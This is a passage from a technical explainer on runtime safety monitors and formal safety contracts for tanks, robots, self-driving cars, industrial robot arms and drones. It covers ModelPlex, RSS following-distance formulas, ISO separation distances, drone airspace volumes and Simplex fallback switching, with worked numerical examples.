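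Without the prediction monitor, the command of 0.4 would go through, and the model monitor would detect the disturbance a second later, when the level was already 10.1. With the prediction monitor, the model monitor still detects the disturbance only afterwards, but the tank has not overflowed and there is time for a safe replacement command.

That replacement command must also be safe under the disturbance. At a level of 10, closing all the valves is safe in the undisturbed model, but an extra inflow of 0.2 per second would make the tank overflow, so the command must drain at least that much.

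Mitsch and Platzer simulated a tank with a capacity of 1 and a cycle of 2 seconds, using only the controller and model monitors. After 4 seconds, the controller commanded too much inflow. The controller monitor caught the command before it took effect, and a fail-safe action drained the tank instead. Between 12 and 14 seconds, a disturbance of 0.05 raised the level. The controller monitor did not detect it because the command was within the limits, but the model monitor did at 14 seconds. The disturbance was small enough that draining the tank then still prevented an overflow. A larger one could have made the tank overflow within those two seconds.

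Frequent alarms from the model monitor are also useful to engineers, because they suggest that the model needs revising.

### What the guarantee depends on

The theorems behind the monitors hold under these conditions:

- Engineers have proved the model safe, and the machine starts in a state that the proof covers.
- The monitor receives a value for every variable that the model changes. Other quantities that matter to safety must behave as the model assumes, while irrelevant ones, such as the water temperature, may change freely.
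- The checks run at most ε seconds apart.
- The real physics deviates from the model by no more than a stated bound.

The starting conditions are easy to check if sensors can measure them. In the lecture slides *Verified Models & Verified Runtime Validation*, Platzer's response to a failed check is to turn the system off. The bound on deviation is much harder to establish, and the guarantee of safety between measurements depends on it.

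Suppose the level is 9.5, the controller orders an inflow of 0.2, and a second later the level is 9.7, as predicted. A monitor that reads the level once a second can't detect a surge that lifted the water to 10.3 between readings before it fell back. But if the disturbance never exceeds 0.2, the level can't have risen above 9.5 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 9.9 during that second.

The same bound makes prediction possible. If the true disturbance is 0.4 instead of 0.2, the prediction monitor still accepts an inflow of 0.3, and the level reaches 10.2 before the model monitor reports anything. Mitsch and Platzer conclude that no controller can guarantee safety if the deviation between measurements is unlimited.

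Without a bound, the monitors still detect deviations at measurement times, and the fail-safe action still starts as early as possible, but there is no proof that this will be early enough.

Engineers have to get the bound from tests, data sheets or knowledge of the site, because the proof does not supply it. In a safety contract, the bound belongs in the assumption. As with any safety property, measurements can refute it but never prove it.

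### From arithmetic to machine code

The ModelPlex proofs are about real numbers, which computers can only approximate, and a programmer or compiler could introduce an error when turning the formula into a program. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) addresses most of these problems with a chain of tools that turns a verified model into machine code and proves that each stage preserves safety.

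The resulting program stores each quantity as a lower and an upper bound, both 32-bit integers, so a comparison can come out true, false or unknown. If the limit on the inflow lies between 0.49 and 0.51 and the controller orders 0.50, the result is unknown. The program treats an unknown result as a failed check and uses the fallback command. Rounding can therefore cause an unnecessary intervention, but can't let a forbidden command through.

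Bohrer and colleagues tested the program on a small wheeled robot that had to stop before an obstacle. The robot was allowed to drive only if its distance from the obstacle was at least the distance it could cover at top speed in one cycle. It started 75 cm away. One controller was deliberately faulty and jumped to top speed near the obstacle. The monitor rejected the command, the fallback took over at about 4.6 cm, and the robot stopped about 2.6 cm from the obstacle.

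The check on the robot's physical motion is looser than the tank's equation. A strict version would require the distance to shrink by exactly speed × time, and would raise an alarm whenever a wheel slipped. Bohrer and colleagues instead require

d⁺ ≥ v·(ε − t⁺)

so the robot needs enough room for the rest of the cycle at its present speed v. This is all that the safety proof needs, and it avoids many false alarms. It also gives less warning. At 25 cm/s with a cycle of at most 0.22 seconds, a robot that has been driving for 0.2 seconds needs only 0.5 cm of room. It could have moved much further than its motors should have carried it without setting off an alarm.

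In simulation, a large disturbance and an obstacle that drove at the robot both set off this alarm. VeriPhy guarantees nothing after that. The program leaves its control loop and hands over to other code, which may try to stop the robot but is not verified. Even before the alarm, the guarantee assumes that the sensors report true values.

### Does real driving software fit a verified model?

A car's driving software is far harder to model than a tank or a slow robot, and engineers usually can't prove much about it directly. Ishii (2026), in *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, tested whether a simple verified model could cover part of it. Autoware is an open-source driving system used in research and on real vehicles. Ishii studied the part that follows a planned path, a series of waypoints that each have a position and a target speed.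 This part repeatedly selects a waypoint ahead and computes the steering and acceleration.

The verified model allows any steering and acceleration that satisfy certain limits, just as the tank model allows any flow up to 0.5. It leaves out how Autoware computes these commands. Ishii adapted the model from an earlier one of a ground robot and proved two properties with KeYmaera X. The first is that, as long as the vehicle respects the limits, it stays within a narrow band around a circular arc to the waypoint, and if it comes within a distance ε of the waypoint, its speed is in the target range. (Here ε is a distance, not a cycle time.) The second is that some sequence of accelerations will bring the vehicle to the waypoint.

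The steering condition is

|k·(x² + y² − ε²)/2 − y| < ε

where the waypoint is x metres ahead and y metres to the left, and k is the curvature of the vehicle's path. The model also requires |k|·ε ≤ 1, which excludes extremely tight turns. For a waypoint 10 m ahead and 1 m to the left, the ideal curvature is 2y/(x² + y²), or about 0.0198 per metre, and the left side of the condition is almost zero. If the vehicle steers 30% more sharply, the left side rises to about 0.30. That violates the condition for ε = 0.2 m but satisfies it for ε = 0.4 m.

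Another condition limits acceleration and requires enough remaining distance to reach the target speed. Ishii derived the monitor by hand, following the ModelPlex approach.

The experiment used 163 driving tasks on a map of Shinjuku in Tokyo. Each ran in a simple simulator that comes with Autoware and in AWSIM, a more detailed one with a physics engine. Seven tasks in the simple simulator and 19 in AWSIM produced no logs because planning or control failed. (An earlier version of the paper had counted 41 further AWSIM tasks as failures, presumably because of a fault in the batch run, and Ishii ran those again.)

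A script then divided the recorded drives into overlapping windows, one starting at every 50th control step. Each window ended when the vehicle reached or passed the waypoint it was following at the start. This gave between 2,651 and 2,817 windows for the simple simulator and between 1,972 and 2,054 for AWSIM, depending on the accuracy setting.

Ishii tested all 42 combinations of seven position tolerances (0.025 to 1.6 m) and six speed tolerances (0.1 to 3.2 m/s). The baseline was 0.2 m and 0.8 m/s.

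| Result at the baseline | Simple simulator | AWSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Complied with the model and reached the target | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| Complied with the model but missed the target | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Broke a condition but still reached the target | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Broke a condition and missed the target | 5.7% | 10.3% |
| Did not meet the model's starting conditions | 9.4% | 11.2% |

No compliant window missed its target in either simulator, at the baseline or at any of the other 41 settings. Among the windows that started correctly and then broke a condition, about 84% missed the target in the simple simulator and about 90% did in AWSIM. The rest still reached the waypoint, so their alarms were false in that respect.

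No compliant vehicle missed its waypoint, which is roughly what the proof predicts, since a vehicle that stays in the band until it draws level with the waypoint has to pass close to it. A compliant vehicle could still stop short, because the proof shows only that suitable accelerations exist, and Autoware might not choose them. Ishii excluded windows that did not cover the whole approach to the target, so a vehicle that stopped short would apparently not have counted as a miss. The result is therefore good evidence that the conditions match the software's actual steering and speed, but weaker evidence that a compliant vehicle always arrives.

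The other settings show how much accuracy the model can promise on Autoware's behalf.

| Position tolerance | Speed tolerance | Complied and reached (simple / AWSIM) | Broke a condition but reached (simple / AWSIM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 m | 0.8 m/s | 63.9% / 43.7% | 6.6% / 3.8% |
| 0.2 m | 0.8 m/s | 83.9% / 77.3% | 1.1% / 1.2% |
| 0.8 m | 0.8 m/s | 84.9% / 80.7% | 1.8% / 2.3% |
| 0.2 m | 0.2 m/s | 70.4% / 66.5% | 3.0% / 2.8% |
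| 0.2 m | 3.2 m/s | 84.6% / 77.7% | 4.5% / 6.4% |

With a tolerance of 5 cm, Autoware often fails to reach the target. With very loose tolerances, it almost always reaches the target, but more of the successful windows break a condition. Ishii concludes that tolerances of 0.2 to 0.4 m and 0.8 m/s best match the software's real accuracy. An engineer could write these tolerances into a contract's guarantee.

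Autoware fitted the model less well in AWSIM, whose physics is more realistic, and a real car on a wet road might fit it even less well. All the driving was in simulation, and the monitoring was offline, with a script reading the logs after each drive. Ishii considers the checks light enough to run during a drive, but left that and any intervention to future work. The study also covers only path following, so a compliant car could follow its path accurately into an obstacle.

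### Monitors that check only the assumptions

To check model compliance fully, a monitor needs a physics model of the machine and measurements of every variable in that model. Several groups have built simpler monitors that check only the designers' assumptions about the surroundings. These can't detect weak brakes or a faulty controller unless one of the assumptions covers them.

In *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments*, Aniculaesei, Howar and colleagues (2016) used a model checker to verify that a simulated delivery robot is stationary before any obstacle reaches it, assuming that no obstacle moves faster than 0.2 m/s. The robot brakes when the distance to an obstacle falls to the sum of its own braking distance, the distance the obstacle can cover while the robot brakes, and a buffer. If braking takes 2 seconds, the robot allows 0.4 m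 for the obstacle's movement, but an obstacle moving at 0.5 m/s covers 1 m, so the robot would begin braking 0.6 m too late.

Their monitor detected obstacles moving faster than 0.2 m/s within a certain radius, and the robot then braked immediately. This kept it safe in some situations that the original verification did not cover. Collisions still happened with very fast obstacles, even when the radius was large. They also happened when the radius was too small, even if the obstacle kept to 0.2 m/s. In the latter cases, the listed assumption about obstacle speed held, but a different condition failed because the robot did not notice the obstacle early enough to stop.

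People can break assumptions too. *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2018) describes a cruise control whose designers assumed that the driver never presses the brake and the accelerator together, and accelerates only when it is safe. Such assumptions speed up verification because the model checker can skip the situations they exclude. In this case, the assumptions reduced the search from 4,906 states to 1,677, and the time from about 31 minutes to 8. However, a real driver may cause the situations that the model checker skipped.

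Ferrando and colleagues therefore generated the environment model and the monitor from the same formal description, so the monitor checks exactly the assumptions used in the verification. They tried this on a version of the cruise control that always lets the driver accelerate. They had verified that once the car believes the situation is safe, it will always eventually believe so again or brake. This holds only if the driver never accelerates in unsafe conditions. In a motorway simulator, a driver who did so could cause a crash. The monitor logged a violation as soon as the driver accelerated unsafely, but it did not intervene.

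A 2017 paper by Desai, Dreossi and Seshia, *Combining Model Checking and Runtime Verification for Safe Robotics*, applies the idea to the boundary between a robot's core software, which makes discrete decisions, and its low-level control. As Ferrando and colleagues and Ishii describe it, the method verifies the core software with a model checker and extracts the assumptions behind the simplified model used for that check. Monitors written in signal temporal logic then check the low-level control while the robot runs. They are meant to detect when the robot does not carry out a movement that the core software assumes.

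An alarm from such a monitor doesn't always mean danger. Ferrando and colleagues give the example of a driver who presses both pedals at once, which the car may well handle. Their monitor can't tell harmless violations like this from dangerous ones, and they left that problem open.

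## Which contracts are used for cars, for robots near people and for drones?

Engineers wrote the quarry hauler's contracts for one kind of site, but many manufacturers and operators can share the contracts for cars, industrial robots and drones. Each of these shared contracts specifies a distance or a boundary that a monitor can check.

| | Cars | Industrial robots | Drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Responsibility-Sensitive Safety | Speed and separation monitoring | Declared flight volume |
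| Main assumption | The car ahead brakes no harder than a stated value | A person approaches no faster than 1.6 m/s | Other operators in the area declare their flights too |
| Quantity checked | Gap to the car ahead | Distance between person and robot | Position and time |
| Promised reaction | Brake at a minimum rate after a short response time | Slow down or stop | Warn nearby flights, then return to the volume or end the flight |
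| Who checks | The car | Sensors and safety controls on or around the robot | An outside service, the operator or the drone |

### Cars: how large a gap is safe?

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). All three worked at Mobileye, a driving technology company. The goal of RSS is that a car never causes an accident and can make up for reasonable mistakes by others. RSS does not require a car to avoid every crash, because no car can. For example, a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, with cars on all sides, cannot stop another car from steering into it.

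The idea comes from the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Human drivers make reasonable assumptions about how badly others will behave, because they could not drive at all if they had to prepare for the worst that every other driver could do. RSS expresses these assumptions as numbers.

The best-known part of RSS is a formula for the gap to the car ahead. It covers a bad case in which the car ahead suddenly brakes hard while the car behind is still accelerating. The car behind starts braking only after a response time ρ. Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, and the car behind accelerates at 2 m/s² until it responds. It then brakes at 4 m/s², while the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s².

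1. During the response time, the car behind covers v_r·ρ at its original speed v_r, or 20 × 0.5 = 10 m.
2. Accelerating adds ½·a_accel·ρ², or ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 0.25 m. The car is now travelling at 21 m/s.
3. A car's braking distance is its speed squared, divided by twice its braking rate. From 21 m/s, this is 21²/(2 × 4) = 55.125 m.
4. The car ahead also moves forward while it brakes, by 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 m, so the formula subtracts this distance.

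Put together, with v_f for the speed of the car ahead, the minimum gap is

d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a_accel·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a_accel)²/(2·a_own) − v_f²/(2·a_ahead)

which gives 10 + 0.25 + 55.125 − 25 = 40.375 m, or about two seconds of driving. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero. The allowance for acceleration costs more than the 0.25 m in step 2, because braking from 21 m/s instead of 20 m/s takes another 5.125 m.

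The formula compares only the places where the two cars stop. This is enough if the car ahead brakes harder than the car behind. After their speeds match, the car ahead is always slower, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped. If the car behind brakes harder, the gap can be smallest while both are still moving. With the two braking rates in the example swapped, the formula gives a minimum gap of zero, but the gap shrinks by almost 1.9 m before it grows again.

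*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a formal proof in KeYmaera X, the theorem prover behind ModelPlex, that cars do not collide if they obey a model of the following-distance rule. The project also derived monitors from the model and used them to measure how well simulated driving matched it.

### What the car must do when the gap is too short

Under RSS, a situation is dangerous when the gap is below the minimum, and the car behind must then give a "proper response". For the first half second it may do anything except accelerate at more than 2 m/s². After that it must brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped, and a stationary car must not set off. The car ahead must not brake harder than 8 m/s².

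A short gap is therefore not a violation in itself, since the car ahead can create one by slowing down. If it drops from 20 to 15 m/s, its remaining braking distance falls from 25 to about 14 m, and the minimum gap grows from 40.4 to 51.3 m. The car behind violates the contract only if it responds too late or too weakly. In the notation of signal temporal logic, the braking rule is roughly

always ( historically[0, 0.5] gap < d_min → braking ≥ 4 or standing still )

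Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that this response prevents rear-end collisions as long as the car ahead keeps its side of the contract and does not reverse. The gap must fall to the minimum before any collision, and that minimum leaves just enough room for the proper response, so the car either regains a safe gap or stops in time. The same argument applies to each later dangerous situation, so the car does not have to predict the whole journey.

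A similar formula covers sideways distance. Two cars are in danger only if they are too close in both directions, and the proper response depends on which distance became unsafe last. Cars driving side by side are always too close lengthwise, so if one drifts towards the other, it must stop drifting. If it keeps drifting, the other car must try to avoid it, unless doing so would cause another accident.

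The car applies these rules to each neighbour separately, then obeys the strictest limit. This works because no rule tells a car to speed up for a vehicle behind it. If one did, a car between a tailgater and a braking truck might have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

At a junction where one route has priority, a car on that route may drive normally as long as a car on the other route can still stop before entering the priority route. But RSS also includes the rule that right of way "is given, not taken", so a car with a green light must still brake for one stuck in the junction if it has enough room to stop.

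The rule also covers pedestrians. If a pedestrian is waiting at a red light on a crossing and a car approaches on green, the car may keep its normal speed. If the pedestrian steps out while the car still has room to stop, the car must brake. If the pedestrian steps out too late for the car to stop and is hit, the car is not responsible under RSS, so a car can fulfil this contract and still injure someone.

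On a residential street, the pedestrian has priority and the car must allow for sudden movements. With a delay of 0.5 seconds and acceleration and braking of 2 m/s², a pedestrian who is standing still could move 50 cm before stopping again. For a pedestrian running at 10 km/h, the paper gives a distance of roughly 15 m, but the same calculation gives only about 5 m.

### Who chooses the braking values?

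An obvious objection to RSS is that it depends on assumed numbers, such as how hard the car ahead can brake, which the car behind cannot know. In the example, if the car ahead brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8, it stops after 20 m instead of 25 m. In the worst case, the car behind then hits it at about 6.3 m/s (23 km/h), despite having kept the required gap and responded properly.

| Change to the example | Minimum gap |
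|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m |
| The car ahead brakes at 10 m/s² | 45.4 m |
| The car ahead stops instantly | 65.4 m |
| The response takes 1 second | 56.5 m |
| The car behind brakes at only 3 m/s² | 58.8 m |

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that their proof fails if a vehicle ahead brakes harder than assumed, but they argue that any assumed limit is a compromise. A car that assumed unlimited braking would have to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, and traffic could not flow normally. They want regulation to settle what human and robotic drivers may assume about each other. The values could differ between human drivers and automated cars, and between dry, wet and icy roads.

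A public number is a good way to settle who is to blame, because every manufacturer then knows what to prepare for. But the car ahead can still brake harder than that number, so whether crashes become rare depends on how often real drivers exceed it. The table also suggests that the objection should focus on the car behind instead of the car ahead. If the car ahead brakes 25% harder, the minimum gap grows by 5 m, but if the car behind brakes 25% more weakly, it grows by over 18 m. Manufacturers can measure their own brakes, but braking also depends on the grip of the road, which changes during a journey.

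IEEE, an engineering association, has since standardised part of this in IEEE 2846, issued in April 2022. According to IEEE's working group on behavioural safety, the standard defines the minimum assumptions about other road users' foreseeable behaviour that developers must consider in a set of traffic scenarios. It applies to safety models in general, including RSS. It does not cover errors in perception and prediction, and it does not guarantee that the whole system is safe.

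A separate guide, IEEE 3321 (IEEE, 2024), describes ways to find reasonable values for the assumptions in a scenario, update them as the scenario develops and validate the choice. The guide now supports the reply to the objection with a procedure, but a developer who follows it can still choose a value that some driver will exceed.

In Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the car does the checking with its own sensors and software. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) points out that this requires the car's full perception system, which is probably too complex to verify. After a crash, investigators could apply RSS's definitions to the recorded data to work out which car failed to respond properly.

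### Industrial robots: how close may a person come?

Factories traditionally use fences to keep people away from robot arms. Speed and separation monitoring lets people and robot arms share the space. Sensors measure the distance to the nearest person, and the robot slows down or stops before that person can reach it.

The method comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, set out its formula for the protective separation distance:

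S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

Suppose a robot arm moves towards a person at 1 m/s while the person walks towards it at 1.6 m/s. The arm's control system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm then slows at a constant rate, taking another 0.3 seconds to stop.

| Term | Meaning | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| S_h | The person's movement until the robot has stopped | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 m |
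| S_r | The robot's movement before it begins to brake | 1 × 0.1 | 0.10 m |
| S_s | The robot's movement while it brakes | ½ × 1 × 0.3 | 0.15 m |
| C | How far a hand or arm can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it | assumed | 0.39 m |
| Z_d | Possible error in the person's measured position | assumed | 0.05 m |
| Z_r | Possible error in the robot's measured position | assumed | 0.01 m |
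| S_p | Protective separation distance | sum | 1.34 m |

The robot must therefore begin its response before the person is closer than 1.34 m. RSS subtracts the distance that the car ahead covers while braking, but this formula subtracts nothing for the person because it assumes that they keep walking towards the robot until it stops.

Integrators, the companies that build robots into production lines, can calculate one fixed protective distance for the worst case or let the system recalculate it as speeds change. Recalculating lets the robot keep working at a lower speed. If the arm in the example moves at 0.25 m/s and brakes at the same rate, it stops in 0.075 seconds and the protective distance falls to about 0.76 m.

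The 1.6 m/s figure is an assumption about people, just as 8 m/s² was an assumption about brakes. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods* (Bricher and Müller, 2025) explains that it applies when the system cannot measure how fast a person moves, and that it rises to 2 m/s at distances below half a metre. Someone running at 3 m/s would travel 1.2 m in the 0.4 seconds before the arm stops. That is 0.56 m more than the formula allows, and the 0.45 m set aside for reach and measurement errors would not cover it.

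The choice of sensor can affect the required safety distance as much as walking speed does. DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026), guidance from the umbrella organisation of Germany's statutory accident insurers, calculates this distance for cameras or laser scanners that monitor a fixed danger area around a robot. Because the area is fixed, the calculation leaves out the robot's own movement. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 480 mm during the total response time of 0.3 seconds. Position errors add 50 mm, and the rest of the distance depends on how small an object the sensor can reliably detect.

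| Smallest object reliably detected | Reach before detection | Required distance |
|---|---|---|
| 55 mm | 388 mm (forearm and hand) | 973 mm |
| 70 mm | 850 mm (whole arm) | 1,450 mm |
| 200 mm | 850 mm (whole arm) | 1,580 mm |

The required distance also includes the object's size, because a sensor may not detect the object until all of it is inside the zone. A sensor with a resolution 15 mm coarser needs almost half a metre more space, because it can miss an arm and may detect only the body behind it.

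When distances are large, work takes longer and people are tempted to cheat. In studies that DGUV describes, cautious workers stayed well clear of the monitored zone, while others took shortcuts through it if that did not slow production much. DGUV recommends fitting the zone closely to the danger area, without corners that stick out into the paths people naturally take.

Several groups have tried to shorten safety distances by recognising who or what is approaching. Most systems stop for a driverless cart as they would for a person. Himmelsbach and colleagues used thermal cameras to tell the two apart, and could detect a person up to 4 m away. Bricher and Müller used a camera and neural networks to locate people and, with some of the networks, individual body parts. Their robot slowed to a speed at which contact would stay within the permitted force and pressure, and it finished a screwing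 task up to 15% faster than with conventional safety equipment. They tested few people and tasks, and state that the system is not certified for safety use.

Computation time also lengthens the distance. Bricher and Müller measured this delay by having the robot's controller flash a light bulb and timing how long the camera system took to detect the flash and slow the robot. The delay was longest when the bulb lit up just after the camera took a picture, because most of the processing then had to run twice. In the example above, each additional 0.1 seconds of delay adds 0.26 m to the distance, because the person covers 0.16 m in that time and the robot covers 0.10 m.

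ISO has since moved this contract into its main standard for robot installations, ISO 10218-2. The second edition, *Robotics* (2025), incorporates most of the requirements of ISO/TS 15066. It has a clause on speed and separation monitoring and an annex on the separation distance, and anyone who claims to follow the standard must also follow the annex. ISO avoids the term "collaborative robot" because only a complete application can be collaborative. For example, the same arm may be safe near people when carrying a box of tissues but dangerous when carrying a hot metal bolt.

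The standard covers workplaces with adult workers and no public access. It excludes service robots that the public can approach, and the hazards of moving an arm around on a mobile platform. A delivery robot on a pavement therefore needs a different contract.

The checks run within the robot installation. The safety functions can be in the robot, in separate protective devices such as laser scanners, or in both. The integrator sets and validates the distances before work begins, but no outside service monitors the robot afterwards.

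### Drones: staying inside a declared volume

A drone operator's contract is a promise about where the drone will be and when. The international standards organisation ASTM defines how operators make and compare these promises in its *Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM) UAS Service Supplier (USS) Interoperability* (2021), known as F3548-21. A UAS service supplier is a software service that helps operators plan drone flights and share their plans.

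Before take-off, the operator declares an "operational intent", which is one or more blocks of airspace, each with a start and an end time. Two flights conflict if their blocks share at least one point in space and their times overlap. Regulators decide which flights have priority and whether flights of equal priority may conflict. If they may not, the flight planned first keeps its blocks.

The operator sizes the blocks by adding up possible errors in the planned path, navigation and flying, and allowing for wind and late departure. The drone must stay inside them for at least a specified percentage of the flight time and exit them only rarely. Larger blocks are easier to stay inside but leave less airspace for other users. Setting the braking values in RSS involves the same kind of compromise.

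Each operational intent is always in one of five states.

| State | When it applies | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | The service has checked the plan against other flights and made it available to other services | The operator can activate it |
| Activated | The operator has started using the declared airspace | The drone must stay inside |
| Nonconforming | The drone is outside the declared space or time, or its position reports have stopped for too long | Nearby flights receive a warning, and the drone may recover |
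| Contingent | The drone can no longer keep to the plan | Nearby flights receive a warning, and the flight can only end |
| Ended | The drone no longer needs the airspace | The service deletes the plan |

Suppose an operator declares a corridor 60 m wide from 10:00 to 10:05. At 10:03 the wind pushes the drone 35 m from the centre line, so it is 5 m outside. The service changes the flight's state to nonconforming and adds a block that covers where the drone could go. It also informs the services that manage nearby flights, which can ask for the drone's current position. If the drone returns to the corridor in time, the service removes the extra block and changes the flight's state back to activated.

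If the drone stays outside the corridor beyond a set time limit, the state changes to contingent. The operator can also declare this state directly, for example after losing control. The service then replaces the whole plan with blocks that show where the drone is likely to go. The flight cannot become activated again, even if the drone flies back into the old corridor. A drone that hovers inside the corridor until 10:06 also violates its contract, because its time there has ended.

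Under this contract, the service responds to a deviation mainly by sharing information. Cars and robot arms brake, but the service does not steer the drone or nearby aircraft. Other operators must plan new flights around the changed volume, and operators with aircraft already in the air decide for themselves what to do. The ASTM standard does not cover last-moment collision avoidance.

The contract also protects only against drones whose operators participate. In its safety case, ASTM estimates that separating flights in advance makes mid-air collisions about 100 to 1,000 times less likely. The estimate depends mainly on how many operators participate and how often drones leave their volumes. A second form of monitoring therefore checks how well each operator keeps to its plans over many flights. An operator whose drones repeatedly leave their volumes may have made the volumes too small or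 misjudged what the drones can do.

### Who watches the drone?

An outside service usually checks whether a drone stays within its declared volume by comparing the volume with the drone's position reports. It treats a long silence as nonconformance because the drone's position is then unknown. This does not work inside a tunnel or an electricity pylon, where the radio link may fail. The aviation authority can then approve another method, such as an onboard monitor or an operator who watches the drone and reports if it leaves the volume.

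The US Federal Aviation Administration's *USS NTAP Service Evaluation Matrix Template* requires drone services that offer conflict detection and conformance monitoring to submit a test report from an accepted source.

Europe calls drone traffic management U-space and the companies that run it U-space service providers. According to ASTM's *Revision of F3548-21 Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)*, the U-space guidance names F3548-21 as a possible means of compliance. The revision is intended to close gaps found in demonstrations and in a comparison with the U-space regulation, and to allow more flexibility when regulators permit flights to overlap.

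*Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities* (Ancel, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes an eight-rotor drone that NASA researchers fitted with SAFEGUARD, a monitor that works independently of the commercial autopilot. SAFEGUARD stores the boundaries of the permitted area and warns when the drone approaches one.

SAFEGUARD also continuously calculates where the drone would hit the ground if it lost all power. If the path of that fall crosses a boundary, the system orders the autopilot to land at once. Ignoring wind and air resistance, a drone flying at 10 m/s at a height of 50 m would fall for about 3.2 seconds and travel about 32 m horizontally. SAFEGUARD would therefore order it to land while it was still about 32 m inside the boundary, much earlier than a service that compares only the drone's current position with the declared volume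 could react.

The team first made 61 flights in which the onboard system only recorded what it would have done, including its responses to other hazards such as weak batteries and nearby obstacles. In another 54 flights, the system could command the autopilot. All the buildings and crowds were virtual, and after each intervention a human pilot flew the drone past the hazard before the automated flight resumed.

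## How does a safe fallback take control in time?

When SAFEGUARD orders a drone's autopilot to land, a simple program overrules a more capable one. Engineers call the general form of this design the Simplex architecture. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the name to a 1998 paper by Seto and colleagues. They credit Lui Sha with applying it to aerospace in 2001, under the motto of using "simplicity to control complexity". The architecture has four parts:

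- The unassured controller does the normal work. It is capable, but nobody has established its safety in advance, often because it is learned or too complex to analyse.
- The monitor checks whether the machine is getting too close to danger.
- The switch passes one controller's commands to the motors and blocks the other's.
- The fallback controller is simple enough to verify. It keeps the machine safe, usually at the expense of the task.

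Engineers have to verify only the last three parts. They can retrain or replace the unassured controller without repeating the verification, as long as the new controller stays within the limits they assumed, such as a top speed.

### The last moment to switch

Suppose a warehouse robot drives towards a wall at 1.5 m/s, and its fallback controller brakes at 1 m/s². The braking distance is 1.5²/(2 × 1) = 1.125 m. From 1 m away, the robot will hit the wall at 0.5 m/s even if it starts braking immediately.

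The recoverable set contains every state from which the fallback keeps the machine safe from then on if it takes over immediately. For this robot, a state consists of a distance d and a speed v, and is recoverable if d is at least v²/2. Once the robot leaves this set, the fallback can only make the collision less severe.

In *Safety Enforcement for the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, de Niza, Andersson and Moreno define a similar set of "enforceable" states. Call it C, and let R(α, s) be all the states the machine could be in one control period after command α in state s. Every state in C must be safe and must satisfy

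for every s in C, there is a command α such that R(α, s) ⊆ C

The definition is recursive because each safe command must lead to a state where another safe command is available.

A state can be enforceable without being recoverable. At 1 m from the wall, the robot might still be able to swerve, but that doesn't help if its fallback can only brake. The switching rule therefore has to be based on what the fallback can do.

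The switch also has to act before the robot reaches the edge of the recoverable set, because switching takes time. Suppose up to 0.1 seconds pass between distance readings, the monitor and switch need 0.05 seconds, and the brakes need another 0.15 seconds to respond. The total delay is 0.3 seconds, and the switching distance is

1.5 × 0.3 + 1.5²/(2 × 1) = 0.45 + 1.125 = 1.575 m

or about 1.58 m.

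| Distance to the wall at 1.5 m/s | What the fallback can do |
|---|---|
| 1.58 m or more | Stop in time, even after the full delay |
| 1.13 to 1.58 m | Stop in time only if the delay is shorter than 0.3 seconds |
| Less than 1.13 m | Reduce the speed of the impact |

If the switch acted only at 1.2 m, the robot would still be in the recoverable set, but it would then roll 0.45 m before braking and hit the wall at about 0.87 m/s.

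| Change to the example | Switching distance |
|---|---|
| None | 1.58 m |
| The delay is 0.6 seconds | 2.03 m |
| The robot accelerates at 1 m/s² during the delay | 2.12 m |
| The brakes are half as strong | 2.70 m |
| The robot travels at 3 m/s | 5.40 m |

The unassured controller is still in control during the delay, so engineers must allow for the worst command it could give in that time. The figure of 1.58 m is enough only if 1.5 m/s is the robot's top speed or something else prevents it from accelerating.

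### When the controller gives no answer

If the unassured controller gets stuck in an endless loop and stops sending commands, a monitor that checks commands has nothing to reject. The motors may keep following the last command, moving the robot another 0.15 m every tenth of a second.

A program that runs too long delays other programs on the same processor, including ones that work correctly, and fails to send its own command on time. De Niza and colleagues solve these problems separately. To prevent the delays, the operating system gives each program a budget of processor time and pauses it when the budget runs out. The paused program still hasn't sent its command, so de Niza and colleagues reserve a little extra time for a "temporal enforcer", a short piece of verified code that sends a simple safe command just before the deadline.

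Suppose a drone's controller runs every 100 milliseconds and should need at most 40 milliseconds of processor time. Engineers reserve 45. If the controller has not finished after 40, the operating system pauses it, and the enforcer uses the remaining 5 to send the command "hover". Liu and Layland showed that all programs on a processor meet their deadlines if the more frequent ones have priority and together they need no more than about 69% of its time. The controller and enforcer together take up to 45%, which leaves about 24% for everything else.

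The paused controller may finish in a later period, but its command will be based on old sensor readings. Designers must decide in advance whether the machine should use or discard such a command.

De Niza and colleagues tested this on a small drone inside a virtual fence. A person with a gamepad stood in for an unpredictable learned program. A separate enforcer checked each command against the fence using Z3, a general-purpose logic solver, but the team could not establish its maximum running time. When the check took too long, the temporal enforcer made the drone hover, and the drone stayed inside the fence. The safety check itself ran late in this test, so the monitor needs a deadline as much as the controller does. The paper does not report the number of flights or late checks.

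### Handing control back

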